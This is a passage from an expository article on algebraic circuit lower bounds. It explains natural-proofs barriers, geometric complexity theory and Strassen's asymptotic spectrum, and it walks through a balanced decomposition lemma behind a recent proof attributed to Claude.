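The method behind the constant-depth lower bounds also has an unconditional limit. C. S. Bhargav, Sagnik Dutta and Nitin Saxena improved the bound of Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas. According to the entry on the list of open problems, they also built a constant-depth circuit, only slightly larger than their lower bound, that computes a polynomial with the highest possible relative rank. Relative rank alone therefore cannot give a much better bound, though a different measure might.

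The algebraic natural-proofs barrier is broader but rests on an assumption. It adapts a 1990s result by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, who showed that if certain cryptographic systems are secure, a large class of arguments cannot prove strong lower bounds for circuits that work with bits.

In the algebraic version, a natural proof supplies a test polynomial Q whose inputs are the coefficients of another polynomial. Q must be zero for every polynomial with a small circuit and nonzero for the hard one, and Q itself must be easy to compute. For example, a polynomial

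ax₁y₁ + bx₁y₂ + cx₂y₁ + dx₂y₂

is a single product of an x part and a y part exactly when ad − bc = 0. The test Q = ad − bc gives 1 for x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which therefore isn't such a product. The rank method works in the same way, because a matrix has rank at most r exactly when the determinants of all its square submatrices with r + 1 rows are zero.

A natural proof always covers approximating circuits too, because if Q is zero for every polynomial in a sequence, it is also zero for the sequence's limit.

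The barrier would apply if polynomials with small circuits were varied enough that no easily computed Q, other than the zero polynomial, is zero for all of them. Nobody has proved that they are. Garlík and colleagues add that this assumption is equivalent to the conclusion that natural proofs don't exist, so it offers no independent evidence. They consider it open whether any convincing hardness assumption can support the barrier for polynomials, as cryptographic assumptions do for Boolean circuits. The barrier also wouldn't rule out a proof that uses a natural argument for one statement and then derives the lower bound from it by other means.

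In October 2026, a month before Claude's proof, Garlík and colleagues showed that VNC², a formal theory that roughly captures reasoning with linear algebra, can prove the known constant-depth bounds. If VNC² can't prove any superpolynomial bound for general circuits, then no extension of the rank arguments behind those bounds can prove one while staying within VNC². Claude's theorem would contradict that assumption only if someone could carry out its proof inside VNC².

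### Elusive functions and geometric complexity theory

Two programmes aimed to get beyond these limits with geometry. In one of them, Ran Raz fixed the layout of a circuit and let its s constants vary. The coefficients of the output are polynomials in those constants, so the outputs of all such circuits lie on a surface with at most s dimensions in the much larger space of coefficients. Raz looked for explicit functions whose values do not all lie on any one such surface, and called them elusive.

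In *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset expansion*, Narayanan (2026) defines a function from n complex numbers to m complex numbers as (s, r)-elusive if its image does not lie inside the image of any polynomial map of degree at most r from s numbers to m numbers.

For r = 1, the curve (z, z², ..., zᵐ) is an easy example of an (m − 1, 1)-elusive map. If it lay in a flat surface of dimension m − 1, some equation a₁z + a₂z² + ··· + aₘzᵐ = b, with the aᵢ not all zero, would hold for every z. This is impossible because a nonzero polynomial of degree at most m has at most m roots.

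Raising r from 1 to 2 makes the problem much harder. Raz proved that an explicit (m − 1, 2)-elusive curve would imply VP ≠ VNP, as long as the degrees of its coordinates grow more slowly than exponentially in m. Almost every polynomial map is elusive with strong parameters, but nobody could prove this for a suitable explicit map.

In July 2026 Narayanan showed that the curve (z, z², z⁴, z⁸, ...), with m coordinates, is elusive for r = 2 and s about m^(9/10) when m is large. This value of s would be good enough, but the degree of the last coordinate, 2^(m−1), is too high. Lowering the degrees to 2^(m^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of m, would have proved VP ≠ VNP.

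The better-known programme is geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in 2001. It starts with the determinant of an N × N table and takes every polynomial obtained by replacing the variables with linear combinations of variables. It then adds all limits of such polynomials, just as x²y is a limit of sums of two cubes. If the permanent had a small determinantal complexity, multiplying it by a power of an extra variable, to make the degrees equal, would give a polynomial in this set. The aim is to prove that this product is not in the set.

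The programme tries to do this through symmetry. Multiplying the table on either side by a matrix of determinant 1 leaves the determinant unchanged. The permanent has far fewer symmetries, mainly reordering the rows and columns and rescaling them by factors whose product is 1. Representation theory, the mathematics of symmetry, breaks the polynomial functions on the permanent's set and on the determinant's set into building blocks. A block that occurs for the permanent's set but not for the determinant's would be an obstruction, which would prove that the permanent lies outside the determinant's set.

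Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that such all-or-nothing obstructions cannot give the separation the programme needs. Their result does not rule out a finer comparison that counts how often each block occurs. The geometric approach also yielded a lower bound of order n² for the version of determinantal complexity that allows limits. Orzel and colleagues report that Joseph Landsberg and Nicolas Ressayre proved an exponential bound for determinants that preserve the permanent's symmetries, but this left open the possibility of a smaller determinant without those symmetries.

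Claude's proof took neither route. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that it uses "essentially no algebraic geometry", and says he doesn't know what this means for the future of geometric complexity theory. The proof still uses a rank argument in only one of its two cases. The other uses diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from everything a given class can compute. A variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory of how tensors compare at large scale, separates the two cases.

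## What is Strassen's asymptotic spectrum?

The asymptotic spectrum is a set of ways to measure tensors. Together, these measures determine which tensors one can convert into which others at large scale. Volker Strassen developed the theory between 1986 and 1991 to study matrix multiplication. In 1969 he had found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Treating a large matrix as blocks within blocks repeats this saving at every level, so the total work for many small matrix products handled together matters more than the work for one.

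This led Strassen to ask more generally when linear maps on each leg can turn many copies of one tensor into many copies of another.

### Restriction

A tensor S is a restriction of a tensor T if applying a linear map to each leg of T gives S. For the polynomials, this means replacing each variable of T with a linear combination of new variables from the same leg's block.

The simplest tensor to start from is the diagonal tensor D(q), which has a 1 wherever all its indices agree and a 0 everywhere else. With three legs, D(2) has the polynomial x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂. Over the rational numbers, suitable replacements turn this into

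½(u₀ + u₁)(v₀ + v₁)(w₀ + w₁) + ½(u₀ − u₁)(v₀ − v₁)(w₀ − w₁).

This expands to u₀v₀w₀ + u₁v₁w₀ + u₁v₀w₁ + u₀v₁w₁. The polynomial has four terms, but it is a restriction of D(2), so it can be written as a sum of two products. In general, a tensor has rank at most r exactly when it is a restriction of D(r).

### Many copies at once

The Kronecker product combines two tensors of the same order. It pairs their indices leg by leg and multiplies the corresponding entries, so the number of legs stays the same and the dimensions multiply. For example, the Kronecker product of D(2) and D(3) is D(6). The Nth Kronecker power of a tensor T is the Kronecker product of N copies of T, which is what "many copies" means in Strassen's question.

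Some conversions are possible only with many copies. Take the tensor W with the polynomial

x₁y₀z₀ + x₀y₁z₀ + x₀y₀z₁.

W has rank 3, so it is not a restriction of D(2). But two products can approximate it, much as two cubes approximate x²y:

(x₀ + εx₁)(y₀ + εy₁)(z₀ + εz₁) − x₀y₀z₀ = εW + terms with ε² and ε³.

Now take the Nth Kronecker power of both sides. The left side becomes a sum of 2ᴺ products, and the Nth power of W is the coefficient of εᴺ on the right. To extract that coefficient exactly, one adds up all the ways in which the three legs can contribute powers of ε whose exponents total N. There are (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 ways, and each needs at most 2ᴺ products. The Nth power of W therefore has rank at most

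2ᴺ · (N + 1)(N + 2)/2.

For N = 10 this is slightly worse than the obvious 3ᴺ. For N = 100 the average factor per copy is 2.18, and for N = 1,000 it is 2.03. The average approaches 2 because the extra factor grows only like N². Zhou proves the general form of this argument, which goes back to Dario Bini and works over every field.

Strassen's definition allows such small factors. S is an asymptotic restriction of T if, for every N, the Nth power of S is a restriction of the product of the Nth power of T and a diagonal tensor D(h). Here h may depend on N but must grow more slowly than every exponential function of N. W is an asymptotic restriction of D(2), with h = (N + 1)(N + 2)/2.

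The asymptotic rank of T is the limit, as N grows, of the Nth root of the rank of the Nth power of T. The asymptotic rank of W is 2. It can't be smaller, because separating one leg of W from the other two gives a flattening of rank 2, so the Nth power of W has a flattening of rank 2ᴺ.

### Spectral points and prices

That last step used the flattening rank to rule out a conversion. A spectral point is any measure that can do this. It assigns a nonnegative number φ(T) to every tensor T of a given order and has four properties:

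- If S is a restriction of T, then φ(S) is at most φ(T).
- The value of a direct sum, which places two tensors side by side in separate blocks of variables, is the sum of their values.
- The value of a Kronecker product is the product of the values.
- The value of D(q) is q.

The flattening rank across a fixed cut is a spectral point. Linear maps on the legs multiply the flattened matrix on the left and right, which cannot raise its rank. A direct sum of tensors flattens to a block-diagonal matrix, so the ranks add. A Kronecker product of tensors flattens to the Kronecker product of their matrices, so the ranks multiply. D(q) flattens to a matrix with q ones in different rows and columns and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is q.

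It is often easier to work with the base-2 logarithm of a tensor's value at a spectral point, because the logarithm of a Kronecker product's value is the sum of the logarithms of its factors' values. For example, D(8) has value 8 at every spectral point, so its logarithm is always 3.

Flattening ranks alone don't settle whether W can be converted back into D(2), because all three one-leg flattening ranks are 2 for both tensors. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (Vrana and Zuiddam, 2026) reports that another spectral point found by Strassen gives W only 3/2^(2/3), or about 1.89, so the conversion is impossible. From N copies of W one can extract a diagonal tensor of dimension about 1.89ᴺ, but not 2ᴺ.

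### Strassen's duality theorem

Strassen proved that S is an asymptotic restriction of T if and only if φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ.

One direction has a short proof. If S is an asymptotic restriction of T, applying φ to the Nth powers gives φ(S)ᴺ ≤ φ(T)ᴺ · h. The Nth root of h approaches 1 as N grows, so φ(S) ≤ φ(T).

The proof of the converse starts with a conversion that fails and constructs a spectral point that rules it out. Suppose S is not an asymptotic restriction of T. The usual proof adds a rule that permits the opposite conversion, from S to T, and checks that this never leads to an absurdity such as turning D(1) into D(2). It keeps adding rules until they permit a conversion in at least one direction between any two tensors.

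All tensors are now in a single order, and the diagonal tensors can be used to measure the rest. The value of a tensor is the infimum of the ratios r/s over all numbers r and s for which D(r) converts into s copies of the tensor side by side. These values have the four properties, and the value of S is at least that of T. To make it strictly greater, the proof applies the same argument with n copies of S in place of S, and D(1) plus n copies of T in place of T, for a suitable n. Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) give a self-contained account of the theory.

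Vrana and Zuiddam compare the theorem to duality in linear programming, where the minimum of one problem equals the maximum of another. The asymptotic rank of a tensor, which is a minimum over ways of writing it as a sum of products, equals the tensor's largest value at any spectral point. To see why, let m be that largest value. The tensor's Nth power has value at most mᴺ at every spectral point, so by duality it is an asymptotic restriction of D(r), where r is mᴺ rounded up. The asymptotic rank is therefore at most the Nth root of r, which approaches m as N grows. It can't be less than m, because a tensor's value at a spectral point never exceeds its rank.

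So we can prove a lower bound on the asymptotic rank by finding one spectral point with a large value, but to prove an upper bound we have to bound the value at every spectral point.

### The triangle and matrix multiplication

The triangle from the earlier state-sum example illustrates this. Its polynomial is Σ x_ca · y_ab · z_bc, the trace of a product of three matrices. As a tensor, it has three legs, x, y and z. Edge a joins x and y, edge b joins y and z, and edge c joins z and x. Let each edge have two possible labels.

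The triangle is the Kronecker product of three edge tensors. The tensor for edge a, for instance, has the polynomial x₀y₀ + x₁y₁, with a one-dimensional leg for z. If a cut separates x from y, its flattening is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has rank 2 and price 1. If x and y are on the same side, the rank is 1 and the price is 0. Every cut of the triangle separates one leg from the other two, so it crosses two edges and misses the third:

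| Spectral point | Edge a | Edge b | Edge c | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening rank, x against y and z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Flattening rank, y against x and z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattening rank, z against x and y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A point with the largest total | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 |

The Nth Kronecker power of the triangle has 2ᴺ labels on each edge, so it describes the multiplication of 2ᴺ × 2ᴺ matrices. The largest value of log₂ φ(triangle), over all points φ of the asymptotic spectrum, is therefore the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest number for which multiplying n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. The polynomial has eight terms, so ω is at most log₂ 8 = 3. Strassen's algorithm uses seven multiplications, which lowers this bound to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The flattening ranks show that ω is at least 2.

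The exact value became known only in November 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), by William Gasarch, the best upper bound in August was 2.37117, from Google DeepMind. OpenAI proved ω ≤ 9/4 in October. Its proof supplies a conversion for every whole number a ≥ 2, which Vrana and Zuiddam state in this form: the multiplication of a⁸ × a⁸ matrices is an asymptotic restriction of a diagonal tensor of dimension (2a − 1)¹⁸. Comparing the prices gives

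ω ≤ (9/4) · log(2a − 1) / log a.

For a = 10 the bound is 2.88, which is worse than Strassen's. For a = 10¹⁶ it is 2.29, and it approaches 9/4 as a grows.

Zhou gives a related inequality that holds at every spectral point for any number of legs. Each leg is given a nonnegative weight. For each pair of legs, the two weights are multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the spectral point's value on a two-label edge between them. Four times the sum of these products is at most the square of the total weight. With three legs of weight 1, the logarithms for the triangle's three edges add up to at most 3²/4, which is again 9/4. For a graph with k points and an edge between every two of them, the inequality gives k²/4, which Zhou reports is the exact exponent for every k.

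To prove that ω is at least 9/4, one had to find a spectral point at which the triangle's total weight is 9/4. Vrana and Zuiddam note that all the spectral points constructed before November were consistent with ω = 2. On 24 November, OpenAI used geometry to construct a spectral point that gives each edge a weight of 3/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

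The triangle with two labels therefore has asymptotic rank 2^(9/4), or about 4.76. This also shows that asymptotic rank is not a spectral point. Spectral points are multiplicative, and each of the three edge tensors has asymptotic rank 2, so if asymptotic rank were a spectral point, the triangle's would be 2 · 2 · 2 = 8.

With these values, duality can settle conversions for which nobody has written down the linear maps. Strassen proved that every spectral point gives the triangle a value t between 4 and 2^ω, which is now known to be about 4.76. Do nine separate 2 × 2 multiplications convert, at large scale, into one 4 × 4 multiplication and twenty separate multiplications of numbers? The nine have the value 9t, and the target has the value t² + 20. Since

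t² + 20 − 9t = (t − 4)(t − 5),

and this is never positive for t between 4 and 5, the answer is yes.

### Why the spectrum does not measure circuit size

A proof of VP ≠ VNP needs lower bounds on circuit size, but a tensor's largest value over the spectrum is its asymptotic rank. Zhou shows that for tensors with three legs, asymptotic rank equals asymptotic circuit size, its circuit version, provided that no leg has redundant dimensions. For tensors with four or more legs, the two can differ greatly.

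If we replace the triangle with a cycle of ten points and give each edge 100 labels, the state sum becomes the trace of a product of ten 100 × 100 matrices. A cut that puts every second point on the same side crosses all ten edges, so the flattening rank is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. The polynomial has 10²⁰ terms, so its rank is exactly 10²⁰. A circuit can multiply the matrices one after another, which takes fewer than 20 million operations even with the schoolbook method. With q labels per edge, the rank of this cycle grows as q¹⁰, while Zhou gives the circuit exponent as 9/4 for a cycle of any length.

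The gap arises because a rank decomposition cannot reuse intermediate results. A circuit can add up many terms partway through, as it does when it multiplies two of the matrices, and use the sum in all later steps.

Reuse also breaks one of the rules on which the spectrum rests. The rank of a Kronecker product is at most the product of the ranks, because one can multiply two decompositions term by term. Circuit size has no such rule. Take four vectors of length n and consider the two polynomials

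(x·y)(z·w) and (y·z)(w·x).

A circuit can compute either of them with 4n − 1 operations. Their Kronecker product is the cycle of four points, which is the trace of a product of four n × n matrices. If circuit sizes multiplied, a circuit could compute this cycle with fewer than 16n² operations. But setting one of the matrices to the identity leaves the triangle, the trace of a product of three matrices, and its partial derivatives with respect to the entries of one matrix are the entries of the product of the other two.

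Gasarch gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 on the number of multiplications and divisions needed for a matrix product. By Baur and Strassen's result on partial derivatives, the trace then needs at least a third as many, or n^(9/4)/6. This exceeds 16n² when n is greater than 96⁴, about 85 million. Zhou uses an example of this kind to show that no constant factor would repair the rule.

A spectral point therefore can't be used directly as a measure of circuit size, but asymptotic restriction still gives information about circuits. Zhou proves that if S is an asymptotic restriction of T and neither has redundant dimensions, the asymptotic circuit size of S is at most that of T, so a lower bound for S also applies to T. The spectrum can determine whether S is an asymptotic restriction of T, but the lower bound for S must come from another argument.

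### The variant in Claude's proof

Strassen's theory also applies to objects other than tensors. According to Zhou, the objects need an addition, a multiplication and an ordering that respects both. The ordering must rank the whole numbers in the usual way, and enough copies of any nonzero object must be at least as large as any other object. One can change the objects, or which conversions between them are allowed, and still have a duality theorem as long as these conditions hold. Vrana and Zuiddam mention applications to the Shannon capacity of graphs, which measures how much information a noisy channel can carry without error.

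In his account of Claude's proof in Computational Complexity, Fortnow doesn't specify which objects the proof's variant of the spectrum compares or which conversions it permits. Taking the largest value of the original spectrum could not have proved the theorem, because a cycle has a small circuit but a very large asymptotic rank.

Duality offers a natural way to divide a proof into two cases. For any two tensors S and T, either S is an asymptotic restriction of T, or some spectral point gives S a larger value than T. In the first case, the proof can use the restriction to replace one tensor with the other. In the second, it can use the spectral point as a measure that is additive, multiplicative and monotone.

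## How does a small circuit become a statement about tensors?

Spectral points measure tensors, so using them to prove a lower bound on circuit size requires a link between circuits and tensors. Zhou uses standard steps to show that if a state sum has a small circuit, its tensor can be written as a sum of simpler tensors, each with low flattening rank across some balanced cut. Proving that the tensor can't be written this way therefore gives a lower bound on circuit size.

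### State sums and their cuts

The state sum of a graph has a block of variables for each point and a shared label for each edge. Take four points with an edge between every two of them, and call the six labels a to f. The state sum is

Σ w_abc · x_ade · y_bdf · z_cef,

added up over all values of the six labels. Every label occurs in two of the four factors, because every edge has two ends. If each edge has two possible labels, each point has 8 variables and the polynomial has 64 products. Vrana and Zuiddam call the table of coefficients a graph tensor, note that it also goes by the name of tensor network, and let the number of labels differ from edge to edge.

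A balanced cut of four points puts two on each side. Suppose w and x are on one side, and y and z on the other. The edges b, c, d and e cross the cut, while a and f stay within a side. Once we fix the four crossing labels, the rest of the sum factors:

(Σ_a w_abc · x_ade) · (Σ_f y_bdf · z_cef).

There are 16 ways to fix these labels, so the state sum adds 16 such products. No two left factors share a term, and no two right factors do, so the sum can't be written with fewer products and the flattening rank is exactly 16. Zhou proves more generally that with q labels on every edge, the flattening rank across a cut is q raised to the number of edges that cross it.

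The earlier cycle of ten points has rank q¹⁰ across the cut that separates all neighbours, but a cut into two runs of five consecutive points crosses only two edges, so the rank there is q². The Petersen graph also has ten points. It consists of a pentagon and a five-pointed star inside it, with an edge joining each corner of the pentagon to a tip of the star. Three edges meet at every point, and every balanced cut crosses at least five of the fifteen edges, so the rank across every such cut is at least q⁵.

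Graphs called expanders keep this property at every size. Each point has at most a fixed number of edges, yet every balanced cut crosses at least a fixed fraction of all the edges. Square grids are not expanders. For example, a straight cut down the middle of a grid of 100 × 100 points crosses only 100 of its 19,800 edges. According to Zhou, Claude's paper and one of OpenAI's manuscripts both use state sums on expanders.

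A superpolynomial lower bound is possible only if the number of points in the graph, k, grows along with the number of labels, q. If d edges meet at each point, the graph has dk/2 edges, so the state sum has q^(dk/2) products. Each block has q^d variables, so the number of products is the block size raised to the power k/2, which is the fifth power for the Petersen graph. A circuit that writes out every product therefore has polynomial size for any fixed graph, however many labels the edges have.

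### Guessing the labels and checking them

The earlier argument that these sums are in VNP treated the labels as 0/1 variables and assumed that only a few edges meet at each point, but neither restriction is necessary.

With more than two labels, each label needs several bits. For example, three labels can have the codes 00, 01 and 10, which leaves 11 unused. As before, we multiply each variable by a factor e or 1 − e for each bit, add up the results for each block, and let g be the product of these totals. If an edge carries the unused code 11, no variable matches, so the block's total is zero.

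Each labelling has exactly one code, so its product appears exactly once when we sum g over all settings of the bits. In characteristic two, two copies of the same product would add to zero.

For the Petersen graph with two labels, g has 15 extra bits. Computing g takes 334 operations: 15 subtractions to form the factors 1 − e, 31 operations at each of the ten points, and 9 multiplications to combine the ten totals. The sum runs over 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings of the bits.

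Zhou shows that the size of the circuit for g, its degree and the number of extra bits are all at most a constant times N log(2N), where N is the total number of variables in the state sum. This holds for any number of points and any number of edges at a point, because N already counts the additional variables at a point with many edges. So state sums of complete graphs, which have an edge between every two points, are also in VNP.

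### Making the circuit respect the legs

Now suppose that a circuit of size s computes the state sum of a graph with k points, so that the tensor has k legs. Every product in the state sum contains exactly one variable from each block, but the circuit's intermediate results don't have to follow this pattern. With one variable x in the first block and one variable y in the second, a circuit over the rational numbers could use

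xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Both squares contain x² and y², which cancel in the subtraction. Multiplying a term by others can't lower its degree in x, so a term with x² can only disappear by cancelling. Such terms never contribute to the final polynomial, so the circuit can drop them as soon as they appear.

To do this, split the result at each gate into parts, one for each set A of legs. The part for A contains the terms with one variable from each block in A and none from the other blocks. The gate for x + y has the part x for the set {1} and the part y for {2}. At an addition gate, the new circuit adds parts that belong to the same set. At a multiplication gate with inputs u and v, the part for A is

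the sum of u_B · v_(A∖B) over all subsets B of A,

where A∖B contains the legs in A that are not in B. When x + y is multiplied by itself, the part for {1, 2} is xy + yx = 2xy, and the squares are gone. The other square gives −2xy, so the final result is (2xy + 2xy)/4 = xy, as before.

Each multiplication gate becomes 3ᵏ products, because each leg can belong to the first factor, to the second, or to neither. Adding these products takes fewer than 3ᵏ additions, so the new circuit has at most 2 · 3ᵏ · s operations. For k = 12, 3ᵏ is 531,441.

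That is harmless for a fixed k, but here k has to grow. The conversion still adds only a polynomial factor as long as k is at most log N, because 3^(log N) = N^(log 3), which is less than N^1.6. When Zhou uses expanders, each label has more than k bits, so N is larger than 2ᵏ and k is less than log N.

The proofs for constant-depth circuits had a larger factor, about dᵈ, because a multiplication gate there can take many inputs, and there are dᵈ ways to distribute d blocks among d factors. When N = 2⁶⁴, those proofs could handle roughly ten legs, compared with 64 here.

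### Walking down to a balanced gate

Every gate in the new circuit covers a specific set of legs, and the output covers all k of them. The next step is to write the output as a sum of products of two factors. In each product, one factor covers more than k/3 and at most 2k/3 of the legs, and the other covers the rest.

To find these products, we start at the output and walk down through the circuit. At an addition gate, both inputs cover the same legs, so we follow both. At a multiplication gate, the two factors split the legs between them. We follow the factor with more legs and keep the other as a multiplier. For k = 12, each path stops at the first gate that covers at most eight legs.

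Suppose the output is the product of a nine-leg gate and a three-leg gate. The walk moves to the nine-leg gate and keeps the three-leg gate as a multiplier. If the nine-leg gate is a sum, and one of its inputs is the product of a five-leg gate and a four-leg gate, the walk continues to the five-leg gate and stops there. The multiplier is now the product of the three-leg and four-leg gates, so it covers the remaining seven legs.

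The walk can't skip the target range. It continues only from a gate with more than 2k/3 legs, and the larger factor has at least half of these, which is more than k/3. The walk also can't reach an input of the circuit before the target range, because an input covers at most one leg.

Reuse makes the number of paths a potential problem. If a circuit has 30 layers and each layer offers two ways down, more than a billion paths lead to the bottom. But every path to a given gate v arrives with a multiplier that covers exactly the legs v doesn't cover. Two arrivals can therefore merge, since

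v · h₁ + v · h₂ = v · (h₁ + h₂).

The procedure works from the top of the circuit downwards and adds up all the multipliers at a gate before moving to the gates below. At every stage, the output equals the sum of the finished products plus the sum of each current gate times its multiplier. Each stopping gate contributes one product, so there are at most as many products as gates.

The argument doesn't limit the size of the circuits that compute the multipliers. This doesn't affect the rank, which is 1 across the cut between the two factors' legs even if each factor is hard to compute.

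The cycle of four points is a simple example. Its state sum is the trace of a product of four q × q matrices X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄. A circuit can compute P = X₁X₂ and Q = X₃X₄ and then sum the products P_ac · Q_ca over all a and c. The walk starts at the output, passes through the additions and reaches q² multiplication gates. It stops there because each P_ac covers two of the four legs, and Q_ca is the multiplier. The result has q² products, which equals the flattening rank across the cut that separates X₁ and X₂ from X₃ and X₄. The rank is q⁴ across the cut that separates X₁ and X₃ from X₂ and X₄, but the circuit doesn't need to use that cut.

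### The decomposition in Zhou's form

Zhou gets a better rank bound by first sorting terms by total degree, from 0 to k, and sorting them by legs only at the end. A multiplication gate then turns into (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 products, which for k = 12 is 91 instead of 531,441. The walk works as before, but with degrees in place of the numbers of legs. It gives products g · h in which the degree of g is between k/3 and 2k/3.

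At this stage, one product can still mix many cuts. If g has degree 5 and there are twelve legs, g can have a part for each of the 792 sets of five legs. The procedure multiplies each part by the part of h that covers the other seven legs and discards everything else. It then groups the results by leg set, and each stopping gate contributes at most one rank-1 product to each set.

The outcome is the balanced decomposition lemma. Let T be the tensor of a polynomial with k blocks of variables, and suppose a circuit of size s computes the polynomial. Then

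T = Σ T_A,

where A runs over the sets with more than k/3 and at most 2k/3 of the legs, and the flattening rank of each T_A across the cut between A and the other legs is at most

C(s + 1)(k + 1)².

The constant C is the same for every circuit, k and field. Zhou credits the lemma to a manuscript by OpenAI and notes that the method resembles that of a 1983 paper by Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff.

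For k = 12, the factor (k + 1)² is 169 and there are 3,003 sets A. Sorting by legs still causes exponential growth, but now in the number of tensors in the sum, which is less than 2ᵏ, and not in the rank of each one.

The lemma extends to approximating circuits. Selecting the terms with one variable from each block is a linear operation on the coefficients, so doing it before or after taking the limit gives the same result. T is then a limit of sums Σ T_A that all satisfy the rank bound, though the individual tensors T_A don't have to converge. In the approximation of x²y by two cubes, for example, each cube had a factor of 1/3ε, which grows without bound, and only their difference approached x²y. A lower bound for approximating circuits therefore has to exclude limits of such sums too.

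### Many cuts at once

If all the products used the same cut, the proof would be nearly finished. The state sum of an expander has rank at least q^(ck) across every balanced cut, for some constant c > 0, so C(s + 1)(k + 1)² would have to be at least q^(ck). With d edges at each point, N = k · q^d, so q^(ck) = (N/k)^(ck/d). The exponent ck/d grows with k, so the bound would be superpolynomial.

But each T_A has low rank only across its own cut. For example, suppose there are twelve legs of dimension n, g is a polynomial in the first six blocks, and h is a polynomial in the last six. Their product has rank 1 across the cut between the first six legs and the last six. A different cut, with legs 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 on one side, splits the legs of both g and h three and three, so each polynomial can have rank n³ across it. The ranks multiply, so g · h can have rank n⁶, the maximum for twelve legs.

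A single product can thus have as high a rank across another cut as the whole state sum. Knowing that T has high rank across every balanced cut doesn't help either, as the earlier sum of three products of inner products showed. The determinant also has high rank across every balanced cut, yet it has small circuits, so the lemma splits it into tensors T_A of low rank.

A lower bound must consider all the cuts together. It has to show that, however one writes T as a sum of tensors T_A over the balanced cuts, at least one T_A has high rank across its own cut. If that rank is always at least R, the lemma gives

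s ≥ R/(C(k + 1)²) − 1.

Since k is at most log N, the division lowers the bound only slightly. If R grows faster than every fixed power of N, so does s, and the family of state sums is outside VP.

Proving such a statement requires a single measure that applies to all the tensors T_A, whatever their cuts. Zhou says that the recent proofs, including Claude's, use the base-2 logarithm of a tensor's value at a spectral point. The sum of several tensors is a restriction of their direct sum, because replacing the separate copies of each variable with a single variable turns the direct sum into the ordinary one. The value of T at a spectral point is therefore at most the sum of the values of the tensors T_A. There are fewer than 2ᵏ of these tensors, so the logarithm of T's value is at most k plus the largest logarithm for any T_A.

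State sums are convenient because the price of a graph tensor is the sum of the prices of its edges, as with the triangle. The price of an edge is proportional to log q, the number of bits in its label. Doubling the number of bits doubles the price of T but leaves the extra k unchanged, so with long enough labels the number of tensors in the sum hardly matters.

The harder requirement is that a tensor with low rank across some balanced cut must have a value well below that of T. The flattening rank across one fixed cut is a spectral point, but it fails this requirement because it gives g · h the highest possible value in the twelve-leg example.

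## How does the proof treat its two cases?

In Computational Complexity, Fortnow covers the proof's two cases, the rank argument and the diagonalization, in one sentence. He doesn't state the condition that divides them, or say whether the diagonalization ends in a contradiction or produces its own hard family. But the theorem's form determines much of what each case must achieve, and Zhou's related proof includes the kind of rank argument the first case needs.

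### Why a proof can argue both ways

Strassen's duality suggests splitting the proof into two cases, according to whether a chosen conversion between tensors succeeds or fails, and deriving a lower bound in each case without determining which one holds.

If the conversion fails, the proof gains a spectral point, which is the kind of measure a rank argument needs. If it succeeds, some tensors are easier to compute than one might expect, which helps diagonalization even though it seems unhelpful for a lower bound. The rank argument therefore probably belongs to the failed conversion and the diagonalization to the successful one, although Fortnow doesn't confirm this pairing.

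A theorem about ordinary computation has the same structure. Ravi Kannan proved in 1982 that for every fixed k, some problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy has no circuits of size nᵏ. NP is the first level of this hierarchy, and problems at higher levels alternate between "there is" and "for all". Diagonalization easily gives such a problem at a higher level. To get one at the second level, Kannan considered satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP.

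If satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, it is the problem he wanted. If it does have them, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level by a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, so that level contains the problem from the diagonalization. Nobody knows which case holds, but the theorem is true in both.

### Prices as distances

The rank argument needs a spectral point that assigns every low-rank tensor T_A in the balanced decomposition, whatever its cut, a much smaller value than it assigns to the state sum T. The flattening rank across one fixed cut can't do this.

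Zhou, building on manuscripts by OpenAI, uses a better measure, which places the legs of a tensor at points in a space. If two legs share a label with q possible values, the weight of that label is log q times the distance between them. The flattening rank is the simplest case, where all the legs in A are at one end of a segment of length 1 and all the others are at the other end. A label shared by a leg in A and a leg outside A then has weight log q, and every other label has weight 0.

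A spectral point must assign the diagonal tensor D(2) the value 2, so a bit shared by all the legs must have weight 1. Not every arrangement meets this condition at first, so for each one we compute the weight δ of such a bit and divide all the weights by it.

For the triangle tensor with two labels per edge, a natural choice is an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, so the total length is 3. In ordinary Euclidean space, δ is √(2π) times the average of the largest inner product between a random Gaussian vector and the vertices. Here δ is 3/2, so the normalized total is 3/(3/2) = 2, which is no better than a flattening rank.

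A tripod does better. The three legs are at the tips of three arms of length 1 that meet in the middle, with distances measured along the arms. The tips are 2 apart, so the edges have a total value of 6. Dividing this by the shared bit's value, 8/3, gives 9/4, the exact matrix multiplication exponent. Each edge gets 2 divided by 8/3, or 3/4.

### One arrangement for every cut

To bound circuit size, Zhou separates the ends of the edges, so that a leg with d edges is spread over d points. A simple version gives each edge e its own unit vector v_e, perpendicular to all the others, and places one end of the edge at v_e and the other at −v_e. The two ends are 2 apart, so a state sum T with m edges and q labels on each edge has price 2m log q, before dividing by δ.

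Let r be the flattening rank of a tensor T_A across its own cut. To bound the price of T_A, we choose two points y and z, then slide every edge end that belongs to a leg in A to y and all the others to z. Sliding an index with q values over a distance ℓ changes the price by at most ℓ log q. This leaves only two sites, so T_A becomes a matrix of rank r whose price is log r times the distance from y to z.

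If y and z are both at the origin, each of the 2m ends slides a distance of 1 and the matrix adds nothing to the bound. The bound is then 2m log q, which comes entirely from T.

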